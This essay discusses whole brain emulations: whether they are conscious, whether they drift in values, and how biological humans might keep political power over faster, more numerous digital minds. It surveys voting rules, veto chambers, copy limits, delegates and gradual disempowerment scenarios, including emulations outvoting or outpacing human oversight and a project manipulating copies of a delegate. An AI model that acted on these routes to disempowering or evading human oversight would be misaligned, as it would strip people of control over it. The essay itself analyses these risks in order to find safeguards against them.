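| Impartial welfare | Very high if emulations live well | High if the emulations are happy | High if the emulations are happy | Much lower, because the emulations add nothing |
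| Biological species | Continues | Continues while the emulations allow it | Ends | Continues |

The hardest case to judge by people's present wishes is one where humans live comfortably but have no influence. Caplan argued on Econlib that biological humans on the sidelines of Hanson's economy deserve no more pity than General Motors' majority shareholders, who don't assemble cars. But those shareholders can replace the board. Humans without influence would be more like pensioners whose former employer can cut their pensions at any time. Someone who only ever wanted a pleasant life may have lost nothing so far, but she no longer has the influence that could help her protect that life.

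The standards diverge most over universal uploading. A reader of Econlib asked how terrible it would be to wake up tomorrow and find everyone running on computers, with unchanged minds and cheap robot bodies. Judged by impartial welfare, it might not be terrible at all, and if psychological continuity is enough for survival, nobody would have died, but the human species would have ended. Another reader doubted that the extinction would be permanent, since making human egg and sperm cells from stored genetic information should be easier than scanning a brain. That's true, but somebody would have to want to do it, and perhaps nobody would once the emulations' values had drifted far enough.

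Consenting to uploading also doesn't mean that people would accept the later drift in their values. A woman might upload because she expects to go on loving her children forever. If, after a thousand subjective years, she remembers them but no longer cares what happens to them, she has lost much of what she uploaded to preserve.

If success is measured by impartial welfare, biological humans can become almost irrelevant. Suppose a trillion emulations live alongside eight billion humans, and each emulation's life is worth half as much as a human one. Humans then contribute about 1.6% of the total welfare. By this standard, an AI that let all the humans die to make the emulations' lives 2% better would have improved the world. But if the world could run only a couple of thousand emulations, as Binder estimates for the hardware of late 2026, biological humans would have nearly all the welfare,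 and the same standard would strongly favour them.

### Caplan and Hanson on replacement

Caplan and Hanson argued about this publicly in June 2016, soon after *The Age of Em* came out. Caplan complained that the book barely covered biological humans. Hanson had told readers it was about their descendants, but Caplan took those descendants to be the biological humans, and thought almost everyone else would too. On Econlib, Caplan said that Hanson had quietly assumed that "Ems are just as human as you or me" while claiming to avoid the philosophy of mind.

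Hanson replied in Overcoming Bias' *Caplan on Age of Em* that this was a complaint about language and emphasis. He said a book that kept replacing "people" with a phrase about machines that act like humans would be unreadable. He also said so little happens to biological humans during the age of em that giving them equal space would have made the book very short. Caplan found this second point bizarre, since Hanson's humans become fabulously rich people of leisure almost overnight. He wanted to know how happy they would be, how many children they would have and what would become of religion.

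Caplan then asked Hanson, on Econlib, to rate three scenarios from 0 (hell) to 10 (paradise): the Earth as it is, the age of em, and an age of em that ends in human extinction within a year. Hanson answered, though he said his values shouldn't affect anyone's view of a book about facts. On a scale from the worst possible future (0) to the best (10), he gave a 2 to humanity continuing without any AI until it died out naturally. He gave the age of em a 5, because it offered a decent chance of going further, and a 4.9 if biological humans went extinct a year later.

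On these numbers, never reaching the age of em would be thirty times as bad as losing every biological human a year into it. Caplan replied that human extinction would be "the worst thing that ever happened" and that even infinitely many ems would not make up for it. He was sure that Hanson would be horrified to watch robots kill everyone he knew, and couldn't understand why Hanson saw no need to reconcile that horror with his optimism about the distant future. Hanson answered in the comments that a loss of 0.1 is huge if the total value of the future is huge. He added that Caplan's horror made sense only to someone who thinks that a creature's moral value depends on which atoms it contains.

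Hanson's last point is hasty. Someone can believe that ems are fully conscious and still be horrified, because eight billion particular people would have died and creating new people doesn't compensate them. Caplan's position also needs more support. If ems are conscious, it is hard to see why no number of happy em lives could offset even part of the loss. His view makes much more sense if ems feel nothing, and according to Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, he doesn't think robots can be conscious.

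Even their factual disagreements involved this issue. Caplan had said that at least 90% of the book's details were wrong if employers copied the most robot-like people and treated them as slaves. Hanson challenged him to check random pages, and after doing so Caplan lowered his figure to 80%. Hanson went through the 23 passages Caplan had picked, set four aside and counted 12 disagreements among the other 19, or 63%. Half of the 12 arose because Caplan thought ems would have no real personalities, preferences or quarrels. Without those, Hanson said, the figure would fall to 31%.

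### Whether an emulation would be conscious

Philosophers disagree about whether software could be conscious. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, contrasts biological theories, on which only living systems can be conscious, with functionalist theories, on which anything organised in the right way can be. He leans towards functionalism. Nobody knows how brains produce experience or how computers could, and he sees no difference between them that would explain why only brains could.

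Chalmers supports this with a thought experiment. Surgeons replace a man's neurons one at a time with chips that respond to every signal just as the neurons did. The man behaves exactly as before and keeps saying that he is conscious. If he were losing consciousness, his experience would have to either vanish suddenly, when a single neuron or a tiny part of one was replaced, or fade gradually. If it faded, at some stage he would be seeing in black and white, say, while sincerely describing a red rose. Chalmers finds both possibilities very hard to believe, and concludes that the man would still be conscious after chips had replaced all his neurons.

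The argument assumes that chips can reproduce everything relevant that neurons do. Mandelbaum (2022), in *Everything and More*, doubts that a wiring diagram would come close. The diagram leaves out chemicals such as serotonin and dopamine, which can silence an entire circuit or change how its neurons fire. In the worm *C. elegans*, they affect every neuron and synapse. A drug can make someone tranquil or excited in minutes, probably without changing any connections. An emulation built from wiring alone might therefore lack the original's moods and drives.

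Mandelbaum also thinks the biological theory of consciousness could still be true. One argument for it, from the philosopher Ned Block, relies on an experiment in which people briefly see three rows of four letters. Without a cue, they can name only three or four of the twelve letters. If they are then cued to report one row, they can name three or four letters from it, whichever row it is. Block concludes that they consciously saw all the letters but could report only a few, so being conscious of something must involve more than being able to report it. Other researchers interpret the result differently, and Mandelbaum doesn't claim that the biological theory is true.

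Supporters of emulation can partly answer him, because they already want emulations to include much more than the brain's wiring diagram. If the missing chemistry matters because of what it does, a more detailed emulation could include it, though he points out that the technology would then take much longer to develop. He also doubts that anything could be motivated without feeling something. If he's right, an emulation without feelings might do nothing, and its developers would soon notice.

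The worse possibility is that the biological theory is true and the emulation works perfectly. The emulation would design AI, tell jokes and beg its operators not to delete it, all without feeling anything. The operators' tests and resets would have wronged nobody, but an AI aligned with such emulations would divert electricity from people who can suffer to programs that feel nothing. If everyone had uploaded, nobody would be left to benefit from the AI.

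Chalmers expects most people to stop worrying about whether emulations are conscious once they have friends and relatives with partly artificial brains who seem perfectly normal. He may be right, but these friends and relatives would seem normal whether or not they were conscious, so their behaviour can't settle the question.

### Whether it would be the same person

An upload might be conscious but not be the person who was scanned. Chalmers imagines scanning a man called Dave without harming him, which leaves a biological Dave and a digital one. Most people would say the biological Dave is the original and should keep Dave's house and friends. If the digital Dave is someone else while the original is alive, it is hard to see how killing the original could make the digital one Dave.

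An equally good argument supports the opposite conclusion. If surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain each month, there seems to be no month in which he dies, so after 100 months he is still Dave, with a wholly artificial brain. The same reasoning applies if they replace it over hours or minutes, and eventually all at once. Chalmers leans towards thinking that people survive uploading, but he is reasonably confident only about gradual replacement and would hesitate before any procedure that destroyed his brain in one go. Today's brain-mapping methods would destroy the first volunteers' brains in this way, so they would have to accept the kind of uploading he is least sure about.

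A compromise, drawing on the philosopher Derek Parfit, is that Dave survives as both men. If so, before the scan he could reasonably look forward to the digital Dave's success as partly his own. After the scan, the two would have separate interests, like Victor and his copy.

Philosophers disagree about whether a person would survive a teletransporter that destroys her body and makes a copy of it. Chalmers reports that in a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, 38% accepted or leaned towards the view that she survives, and 31% the view that she dies. Among those who thought personal identity was psychological, 67% said she survives, compared with 12% of those who thought it was biological.

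For *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers surveyed 1,785 English-speaking philosophers. This time about 40% called the teletransporter death and 35% survival. This survey covered a broader group of philosophers than the earlier one, so opinion may have shifted less than the results suggest. Fewer philosophers would probably count uploading as survival, since a person who goes through a teletransporter still has a biological brain.

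People who work on preserving bodies for future revival are more hopeful. For *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025) sent a questionnaire to 46 researchers, clinicians and others in the field between April and June 2025, and 22 replied. The questionnaire asked respondents to imagine the best possible whole brain emulation of themselves, or of someone they knew who had signed up for preservation.

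| Would it be revival, with continuity of experience? | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly or fully expect so | 13 | 59% |
| Lean towards yes | 3 | 14% |
| Unsure | 1 | 5% |
| Lean towards no | 1 | 5% |
| Mostly or fully expect not | 4 | 18% |

So 73% at least leaned towards yes and 23% towards no. Even a random sample of 22 people would have a margin of error of nearly 20 percentage points, and this sample wasn't random. McKenzie and colleagues recruited through their own networks and the speakers at a conference, and they warn that people who choose this work are likely to be optimists. Yet almost a quarter of even this group doubted that emulation would bring anyone back.

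One respondent pointed out that a faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about uploading would, by definition, still be enthusiastic. The first uploads could therefore sincerely say that they had survived without giving the rest of us much reason to believe it.

In Cryosphere Press' *The Cryonics Survey of 2022, part 2*, 43% of respondents said they cared as much about the person they would be 200 years after a destructive upload as about themselves today. Most did not, even though the survey was about freezing people for later revival. The results don't establish who would survive an upload, but they are some evidence of what people want now. For everyone to upload willingly, a great many people who now think uploading would kill them would have to consent.

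### Whether drift is anything new

Hanson also answers people who fear that emulations' values will drift by saying that ours would have drifted anyway. *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, on Overcoming Bias, argues that human cultures are very flexible and have changed at roughly the pace of technology and the economy, and that this pace will probably rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. Our descendants will then have very different values from ours, even if nobody ever builds an AI.

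He also thinks it's a mistake to treat artificial minds as rivals. In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), he calls them "literally our descendants", because they will inherit our culture, including laughter, friendship, music and law. He compares people who fear them to someone who wants to keep everyone on Earth in case space settlers one day outnumber those who stay. Until anyone leaves, the settlers are just children we might have, so there is no one to be hostile to. The comparison fits emulations even better than other AI, because an emulation would start with a particular person's memories and loves.

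Hanson's *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025) reviews a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that nobody can predict what a trained AI will want once it is powerful. Hanson objects that the same reasoning would condemn any descendants changed by culture or natural selection. Some people reply that AI would change much faster, but Hanson doesn't see why clock time should matter rather than how much the creatures involved have lived through.

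The speed of cultural change matters a great deal to people who are still alive. No ancient Roman had to live under laws written by people with twenty-first-century values. But if emulations went through a thousand years of cultural change in one calendar year, a woman who was 40 at the start would have to live with the result at 41. Hanson conceded much of this in the earlier post, where he said that strange and more powerful descendants might overlap and conflict with us.

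It's also unclear how much values have changed. Caplan sees "a largely constant human nature" and finds Shakespeare's characters more believable than those in modern fiction. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Lantz paraphrases a debate in which Hanson says ancient people would dislike that we ignore their gods, talk back to our elders, and put romance ahead of family duty. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, replies that an ancient Greek would be shocked at first but would come to see a lot of good in our world. He thinks that, on reflection, most people from the past would even accept that we were right to abolish slavery.

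Mowshowitz's reply depends on distinguishing change that people would endorse on reflection from change that selection imposes on them. Suppose a lineage of emulations starts to care about the suffering of digital minds because it has found good evidence that they suffer. Its founder would probably agree if she could see the evidence. Now suppose the lineage stops caring about friendship because copies without friends work longer hours and can pay for more copies. The copies who valued friendship have been outnumbered, but nobody has discovered anything that would persuade the founder that friendship is worthless.

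The distinction depends on whether the founder would approve of the change as well as on what caused it. Hanson says that arguments have rarely changed people's values much, and that people mostly go along with the world around them. Even if he is right, a Greek might still approve of the results. Selection could also produce something the founder would welcome, such as greater honesty, but this would be a coincidence, because selection would have favoured honesty for being profitable whether or not she approved.

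Asking the drifted emulations whether they are happy with their values doesn't help much, because nearly anyone is glad to have the values they have. A society of torturers might be delighted that nobody had interfered with its development. Asking each generation about the next could also be misleading. Suppose emulations keep 95% of what they care about every 25 subjective years, and everyone finds the latest change acceptable. After a thousand subjective years, nobody would have objected, but only about 13% of the original concerns would be left.

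Hanson raises a harder problem, which is that people don't know what they want to preserve. In a conversation with Katja Grace, as paraphrased by Lantz, Hanson imagines a fan who would accept losing a favourite song as long as hip hop survived, or losing hip hop as long as music did, or even losing music if people enjoyed something similarly complex and skilful. He sees no principle for deciding where to stop. Grace admits that she isn't sure what she fundamentally values, but she is fairly sure that a world where nothing happens except that a number in a ledger goes up would lack it. This seems a reasonable answer, since some futures are clearly unacceptable even though the boundary is vague.

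Hanson also fears that preventing drift permanently might require a world government that controls what everyone's descendants may become. He would rather have strange descendants spread through the galaxies than familiar ones slowly decay in the solar system. He still considers some change harmful, and in an interview for The Trajectory he warns that humanity is losing its ability to adapt and that something more adaptive may replace our present world order. He judges a culture by whether it can last, so a culture could meet his standard even if everyone alive today would have hated it.

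### Whether the same distrust applies to other humans

If people shouldn't trust a powerful AI whose values differ slightly from theirs, perhaps they shouldn't trust each other either. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith explores this in his essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*. He starts from Yudkowsky's view that value is fragile, so a powerful AI with almost the right goals could create a future worth almost nothing. Two sets of goals may favor the same everyday choices but lead to completely different futures when a very powerful agent pursues each to the limit.

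Carlsmith points out that human values can also diverge when people have enough power. Someone who wants as much happiness as possible and someone who wants as little suffering as possible will usually agree about ordinary decisions, such as funding a hospital. With unlimited power, the first might fill the universe with bliss, while the second might empty it of life to prevent suffering. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with a future in which people have wonderful experiences inside machines and no contact with reality. Yudkowsky uses such a future as an example of one that has lost its value, and by that standard these friends are as dangerous as an AI that wants only paperclips.

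Carlsmith thinks many humans, given such power, would do far better than an AI that fills the world with paperclips. But he also thinks that anyone who relies on the fragility of value, the idea that tiny differences in values lead to disaster, has to explain why it wouldn't apply to other people as well. Taken to an absurd extreme, the same reasoning implies that a person can't even trust who they will be tomorrow, because reading a book might change their values slightly.

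Humans might mostly agree if they thought for long enough. Carlsmith calls this a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. If it's false, people judging an emulation-built AI after informed reflection would not reach a single verdict. A devout farmer and a committed transhumanist might both learn every relevant fact, think for years, and still disagree about whether a world of uploads was a success.

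A woman who would trust her neighbour with great power has some reason to trust a faithful emulation of him, and perhaps even one whose values have drifted a little. If she wouldn't trust him, a perfect scan of his brain shouldn't reassure her. But the emulation would have different needs even if its values matched his exactly. However selfish the neighbour is, he needs clean air and food, so he has reason to keep the planet habitable. His emulation needs electricity and cooling, and might have no personal use for a breathable atmosphere.

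Carlsmith suggests that much of the problem comes from imagining anyone as dictator of the universe. People live together fairly well without sharing all their values, partly because checks and balances stop any one person from gaining absolute power. He warns, though, that having many powerful agents isn't enough, because somebody who cares about humans must have enough power to protect them. If the world were divided between AIs that want staples and AIs that want thumbtacks, humans might not survive even though there was no dictator.

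A commenter on the essay objected that adding people with different values needn't make anyone worse off. Each of us has a smaller share of power on an Earth of 8 billion people than we would on one of 800 million, but hardly anyone would be better off in the less populated world. The commenter doubted that he would be worse off living among 80 billion minds of human ability, even if 90% of them were AIs.

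That seems right as long as the newcomers trade with everyone else and quarrel among themselves as much as people do. The commenter conceded that it could go very badly if they were warlike or formed a natural coalition against humans. Emulations descended from a few hundred people would form one much more easily than eight billion strangers would, because they would all need electricity and would share the memories of those few hundred people.

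## How a slow and outnumbered human population could keep a political voice

Even emulations that weren't hostile could leave biological humans without a say, by outvoting them or by deciding a question before the humans had finished reading the proposal.

### Thirty days to comment

Suppose a government gives the public 30 days to comment on a plan for a superhuman AI. An emulation running at five times human speed would experience the consultation as 150 days, which is no longer than many planning inquiries today. At 1,000 times human speed, it would feel like about 82 years. If the AI takes 20 subjective years to build, the slower emulations would need four calendar years, while the faster ones would need about a week. If the faster ones started when the consultation opened, their AI could be running three weeks before the deadline for comments.

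Elections have the same problem. A four-year presidential term would last 20 subjective years for emulations running at five times human speed and 4,000 for those running at 1,000 times. If the faster emulations instead voted every four subjective years, there would be an election every 35 hours, and biological voters would have little time to learn about the candidates.

As emulations run faster, overseeing their work on an AI project takes more human checkers, and the emulations wait longer in subjective time for each review. If checking a piece of work takes a tenth as long as doing it, an emulation with a speed-up of *s* keeps *s*/10 biological checkers busy. That is half a person at five times human speed and 100 people at 1,000 times. A rich government could hire 100 checkers, but it couldn't make them read faster. If a reviewer takes three minutes to read a page, an emulation running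 at 1,000 times human speed waits 50 subjective hours for the review.

If a project may go ahead unless a human objects in time, the emulations' speed makes the right to object almost useless. But if it needs signed human approval, the emulations can't proceed without it, however fast they think. Operators could spare them 82 years of waiting by slowing or pausing them. The bigger problem is that rivals may not wait. In *The Age of Em*, the economy doubles every few weeks, so a project that stopped for a month might find its rivals twice as big when it resumed.

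### Counting votes

Emulations could also win by numbers. If *H* biological humans have one vote each and *E* emulations have *w* votes each, the humans' share of the vote is

*H* / (*H* + *wE*).

The table assumes 8 billion humans and 80 billion emulations. Its last row also assumes that all the emulations descend from 1,000 people, because Hanson expects the 1,000 most productive lineages to earn most of the wages.

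| Rule | Votes per emulation | Humans' share of the vote |
|---|---|---|
| One vote per mind | 1 | 9% |
| Votes weighted by subjective time, at 5 times human speed | 5 | 2% |
| Votes weighted by subjective time, at 1,000 times human speed | 1,000 | 0.01% |
| One vote per originally scanned person | 1/80,000,000 | Over 99.9999% |

If emulations are people, the obvious rule of one vote per mind would reward copying, because a faction that expects to lose an election could make more supporters. Hanson suggested in 1994 that "one man, one vote" might need substantial modification, and he concludes in *The Age of Em* that one vote per emulation works badly. Price is probably part of the problem. The cost of running an emulation is roughly proportional to its speed, so the hardware that runs one at 1,000 times human speed could instead run a million at a thousandth of human speed, each with a vote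 but almost no time to consider the election.

Weighting votes by subjective time prevents that trick, since the million slow copies would together have no more votes than the single fast one. It also has a reasonable rationale, since a four-year government would last 40 years for an em running at ten times human speed. In *Ideas wanted*, a 2013 forum thread that collected suggestions for a Future of Humanity Institute project on democracy among ems, one participant asked whether such an em should therefore get ten times the voting power. Another replied that if ems can convert money into speed, this roughly means more power for the rich. Hanson thinks speed-weighted voting is feasible but would require intrusive monitoring, presumably because officials would have to know how fast every mind was running. Biological humans would do worst under this system, since they can't buy speed.

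A third proposal from the thread is to divide a person's vote whenever she makes a copy, so that the total never grows. Copying then has no effect on an election until somebody changes her mind. This protects people who never copy themselves, but it is hard on the copies. In the example, 80 million emulations would share each vote. Two emulations sharing a vote might have separated 500 subjective years ago and now disagree about everything, and neither chose to be one of 80 million. Biological humans would make nearly every decision for a population ten times their size, much as empires did for their colonies.

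Making new copies wait for the vote, as children do, doesn't work well at high speeds. At 1,000 times human speed, a copy would live through 18 subjective years in less than a week, while a wait of 18 calendar years would last 18,000 subjective years.

Humans might keep a political voice without a majority. Hanson thinks shifting coalitions of lineages may dominate the emulations' politics. If two such coalitions held 46% and 45% of the vote, humans with 9% could give either one a majority, so both would have reason to seek human support. With 0.01%, humans would matter only in a near tie. Even 9% wouldn't help on a question that united the emulations against humans, such as who gets the electricity. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes a scenario in which robots become legal persons and humans have relatively little political power even as a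 bloc.

### Rules we would accept for ourselves

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) accept that ordinary democratic principles would give political control to digital minds once they were a huge majority. Digital minds would then control the property system and welfare payments, whose funding rapid copying could exhaust. Preventing them from gaining political control would mean either favouring humans or restricting copying, and each conflicts with a principle many people hold.

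They suggest asking whether we would accept the same rule for humans who had the same powers. If people could pour garden waste into a reactor and get a baby every few minutes, governments would probably limit births. Parents might have to post a bond to cover each child's needs, or apply for a permit under a quota. And if people could duplicate themselves, countries would probably change their constitutions so that elections didn't depend on who could afford the most clones. For example, a person who made copies of herself might have to share her vote with them.

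This is a good test, and it supports dividing a vote when someone makes a copy. It gives much less support to dividing the vote forever, since nobody expects the great-grandchildren of a large family to share one vote just because they have a common ancestor.

The test also makes it hard to favour humans merely for being biological. Shulman and Bostrom think some digital minds may be so unlike us that treating them differently wouldn't be objectionable discrimination, but they say this doesn't apply to whole brain emulations. They still think preserving existing humans' property and some social privileges is defensible as a practical compromise. They note that societies already protect minorities that are expensive to support, such as the elderly, white rhinos and the British Royal Family.

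The digital minds might give up very little in such a compromise. Shulman and Bostrom imagine giving 99.99% of resources to the minds that get the most wellbeing out of them and 0.01% to humans. Total welfare would be almost as high as possible. From an ordinary human perspective, the result might be more than 90% as desirable as humans having everything, because digital minds would make the world astronomically rich.

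By coincidence, 0.01% is also the humans' share of the vote if votes are weighted by subjective time and digital minds run at 1,000 times human speed. That share of resources could make humans very rich, but they would have too few votes to stop anyone from taking it away. Shulman and Bostrom agree that the harder problem is making the arrangement last. They suggest, among other things, creating a supermajority of digital minds who want to uphold it. But *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman 2023) says that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either modify one-person-one-vote or regulate the creation of such minds. A government that copied only minds friendly to humanity would be using that same power to pack the electorate, even if for a good reason.

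### A chamber with a veto

A constitution could instead reserve seats for biological humans, or give them their own chamber with a veto. Reserved seats would have little effect unless they came with a veto or the emulations were divided. The veto would have to be limited to a short list of subjects, such as constitutional amendments and the goals of any AI powerful enough to ignore the law. If the chamber had to approve everything, fast emulations might wait subjective decades for permission to repair a cooling system. That would be unfair to them, and they would soon look for ways around the chamber.

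Courts and police would enforce the veto, but by then most judges and police officers might be emulations. Physical control would be more reliable. For example, biological officials could hold half the keys needed to start any computer above a certain size, although this would stop working once somebody built a large computer without locks.

Emulations might also pay humans to give up a veto over superhuman AI. If humans owned 1% of the world's wealth, emulations could double the wealth of half the human population by spending about 0.5% of their own. Humans might find this offer very attractive, but they could sell the veto only once.

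The chamber might instead survive but lose its influence. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that institutions which see human judgment as an expensive bottleneck will bypass it, and that people become less able to exercise it each time this happens. Eventually people still have voting rights and formal authority, but the real decisions happen elsewhere. A chamber that can't understand the AI designs it votes on would already be far along in this process.

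### A year's delay before anything irreversible

A law could require a calendar year to pass between finishing a superhuman AI and switching it on. Biological humans could use the year to study the design, argue about it and vote. Whoever controlled the computers would have to enforce the law.

A one-year delay would last five years for builders running at five times human speed, which seems tolerable. At 1,000 times human speed, it would last a thousand years, and the builders' values might drift a long way. A delay meant to protect humans could then make the builders much more dangerous, and they might start revising the design. The law would therefore also have to freeze the design, and either pause the builders or return them to their saved states.

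It is also hard to tell which decisions are irreversible. A government might let emulated judges hear traffic cases, then contract disputes, and finally constitutional appeals. It could reverse each step at the time, but after the last one there might be no experienced biological judges left to take over. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), humans routinely delegate decisions without losing control because they can still change the objectives, the rules and who has authority. They become permanently disempowered when they lose that influence and have no realistic way to restore it. By this criterion, closing the last law school for biological students might deserve a longer delay than building a thousand new data centres.

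The delay would have to apply everywhere at once, since a country that ignored it would gain a year on all the others.

### Limits on copying

If each mind had one vote, 8 billion humans would have to limit emulations to 8 billion to keep half the votes. If votes were weighted by subjective time and emulations ran at 1,000 times human speed, the limit would be 8 million.

To enforce any limit, inspectors would need to be able to check every computer that could run a mind. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson says strong global coordination could regulate copying, but only with strong surveillance that would be hard to manage. Bostrom and Shulman think society will need such monitoring anyway, to protect the minds running on those computers.

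One uncooperative country could quickly defeat the limit. If it began with 1% of the world's emulations and let them double every month while other countries held their numbers steady, it would in less than seven months have as many as the rest of the world combined.

Punishment might not deter illegal copying. Bostrom and Shulman point out that our legal sanctions rely on individuals' fear of punishment, which a superorganism's members may not share. Courts might have to act against the group's goals or the people who created it. A participant in *Ideas wanted* suggested that anyone who makes an illegal copy should forfeit her property and rights to it. Someone else asked what would happen if she made 100 copies before the police stopped her. Each copy would then get a hundredth of a vote, which might be acceptable, and a hundredth of a minimum income, which might not be enough to survive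 on.

Another participant compared limits on copying to copyright law, and predicted that they would lead to either a huge majority of unlicensed copies without votes or a brutally policed underground. The bond that Shulman and Bostrom mention seems better, because the creator has to pay it before making the copy. Rich lineages could still buy a lot of votes this way, unless their copies also had to share a single vote.

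### Delegates who think at emulation speed

Biological humans could try to keep up by sending emulations of their own. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025), a paper about how people could lose influence without a sudden AI takeover, suggests developing AI delegates that faithfully represent people's interests and can cope with faster competitors. In a world of emulations, a district could elect a woman, scan her, and send her emulation to a parliament that works at a thousand times human speed. The district would regularly replace the emulation with a new scan of the woman to keep it from drifting too far from the people it represented.

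If each delegate should run for no more than one subjective year before being replaced, the district would need a new one every 73 days at five times human speed and every nine hours at 1,000 times. Few people would accept a brain scan every nine hours. Operators could instead scan the woman once a year and restart the delegate from that scan a thousand times, but it would forget the negotiations at each restart and have to rely on its notes.

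A more serious obstacle at first is that, as long as scanning destroys the brain, the district could scan its representative only once, and each true renewal would kill another volunteer. Until safer scanners existed, the district might have to use a designed AI trained on its residents' opinions. That AI could make up an answer to any question the residents had never considered.

There would also be very few delegates. Binder thinks today's hardware could run roughly 2,000 emulations. Even if all of them were delegates, each would represent four million people.

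An emulation that serves as a delegate for biological humans has a personal interest in cheap electricity for servers from its first day. Biological humans could limit the effect of this conflict of interest by letting delegates negotiate but keeping the final decision for themselves. At 1,000 times human speed, the delegates might spend a subjective decade working out an agreement in less than four days. Their constituents could then take a month to accept or reject it.

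Delegates might be most useful as inspectors. *The Age of Em* describes a "safe", a sealed computer that two short-lived copies can enter and that outputs only a single yes or no. A copy of a human delegate could enter one with a copy of an AI project's chief designer, read all the secret plans, and answer only whether biological humans should approve them. Biological humans would have an informed opinion within minutes, and the plans would stay secret.

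The humans would need to supply the safe, or at least examine it, and guard the delegate's file. Bostrom and Shulman warn that anyone with exact copies of a mind can experiment on them to find its psychological weaknesses, then apply what works to the whole lineage. A project that stole the file could test versions of its presentation on ten thousand copies and show the real delegate the one that persuaded the most.

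### Offices that speak for future people

A few governments have appointed officials to represent people who will be born too late to speak for themselves. Israel's parliament created a Commission for Future Generations in 2001. Its commissioner, the retired judge Shlomo Shoham, could examine bills and ask for time to prepare an opinion, which in practice let him delay legislation. The parliament didn't appoint a successor when his term ended in 2006, and it later abolished the office.

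In 2008, Hungary's parliament elected the environmental lawyer Sándor Fülöp as commissioner for future generations. He investigated complaints and commented on bills. A new government merged the separate ombudsmen into a single office from 2012, and the commissioner for future generations became a deputy with weaker powers.

Wales has had a commissioner for future generations since 2016, under a 2015 law. The commissioner can advise public bodies, review their decisions and make recommendations. Those bodies must respond publicly, but the commissioner can't block anything. Sophie Howe, the first commissioner, opposed a new motorway near Newport, and the Welsh government cancelled it in 2019, though cost was also a reason.

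The Israeli office, which could slow parliament down, lasted one term, while the Welsh one, which can mostly only advise, still exists. Three cases can't establish a rule, and Hungary's commissioner was only one of several ombudsmen to lose a separate office. But all three offices depended on parliaments elected by the people they were supposed to restrain. An emulation majority that could abolish the humans' office by an ordinary vote would be similarly tempted to do so.

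Biological humans would have some advantages over the unborn. They could complain, even if slowly. They could also dismiss a representative who served them badly, or say that they wanted their office back.

### When a state no longer needs its people

Kulveit and colleagues give a reason to expect such protections to weaken. They argue that governments listen to people partly because people vote, but perhaps even more because governments need them. States have needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers, so they have built schools and extended political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd. The economy also depends on people. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy.

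If machines can do all this work better, competition pushes companies and governments to use them, even if no AI plots against anyone. People keep their votes, but officials have less to lose by ignoring them. Trying to solve the problem in one area can make it worse in another. For example, if a state taxes AI companies to support unemployed citizens, those citizens depend on a state that no longer depends on them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to "rentier states", which get most of their income from sources such as oil and so need less from their citizens.

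The paper is mostly about designed AI. A state run by emulations would still need willing people, since an emulated soldier can refuse to shoot. She might well refuse to shoot biological humans if she remembers being one. But the government could delete any soldier who refused and make a thousand copies of one who agreed.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment show society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He argues that the feedback loops in these accounts only make matters worse, whereas real people notice what is happening, organise and fight back. He borrows an image from *War and Technology*, Roland's book on military history, in which a new technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it.

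This is a fair criticism of any scenario that takes decades. It is weaker if emulations are fast, because people need time to organise, and Hanson expects the whole age of em to last only a year or two. Jedlička also thinks the expectation of advanced AI could cause upheaval before the technology arrives. If so, opposition to emulations might be strongest while they are still in the laboratory, when it would have the best chance of working.

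*Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) gives Norway as a counterexample to the fear that mineral wealth harms democracy. Norway invests its oil profits in a fund that plausibly benefits most of its citizens. But Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it still needs its citizens to work and to defend the country.

*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) concludes that governments should tax AI before they lose all incentive to look after their citizens. The advice is sensible, but the paper exaggerates in saying that most citizens of rentier states, including Saudi Arabia, live in abject poverty. Most Saudi citizens are fairly comfortable but have very little say in how their country is run. Biological humans in a rich emulation economy might also be comfortable and have little political influence.

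Caplan wrote on Econlib in 2016 that biological humans will remain in charge of politics and business if emulations are psychologically robot-like. But such docile emulations would obey whoever employed them, so most biological humans might still have no influence over the AI that the emulations built.

### Bargaining before the first scan

Biological humans will never be in a stronger position than before emulations exist, when they own every computer, cast every vote, and can refuse to build the scanner at all. Their advantage would outlast the arrival of the first emulation. If 2,000 emulations doubled in number every month, they would take about 22 months to outnumber 8 billion humans. If votes were also weighted by subjective time and emulations ran at 1,000 times human speed, they would have a majority after about a year. Early emulations would probably be too slow and expensive to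 multiply or run that fast. Humans might therefore have time to learn what emulations were like before settling the terms, as long as they didn't wait until they were losing votes.

Humans would need more than promises to keep a political voice. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026), a theory of why capitalism survives unrest, argues that concessions made under a temporary threat aren't credible once the threat has passed. To make them last, rulers must turn them into institutions, such as the right to vote or constitutional social rights. It cites research by Aidt and Jensen showing that extensions of the vote in European countries between 1820 and 1938 tracked signs of a revolutionary threat.

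Biological humans would be like the workers in this theory, but their threat would be temporary. They could refuse to supply computers and electricity only until emulations could produce their own. European workers were still needed after they won the vote, and could strike if a government tried to take it back. Biological humans would have no such threat once emulations could supply themselves, so a constitutional right alone might not protect them for long.

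Bostrom and Shulman suggest that "treaty bots", AIs built to enforce an agreement, could protect minority rights. Two sides that distrust each other could build one together, but the more capable side might hide a flaw in it. The less capable side could instead design the bot and let the other inspect it, which fails if the designers can't make one good enough. Biological humans would probably be the less capable side, so they would do better to start before the gap became too wide. But a treaty bot strong enough to restrain an emulation-built AI would be a very powerful AI too, and someone would have to align it first.

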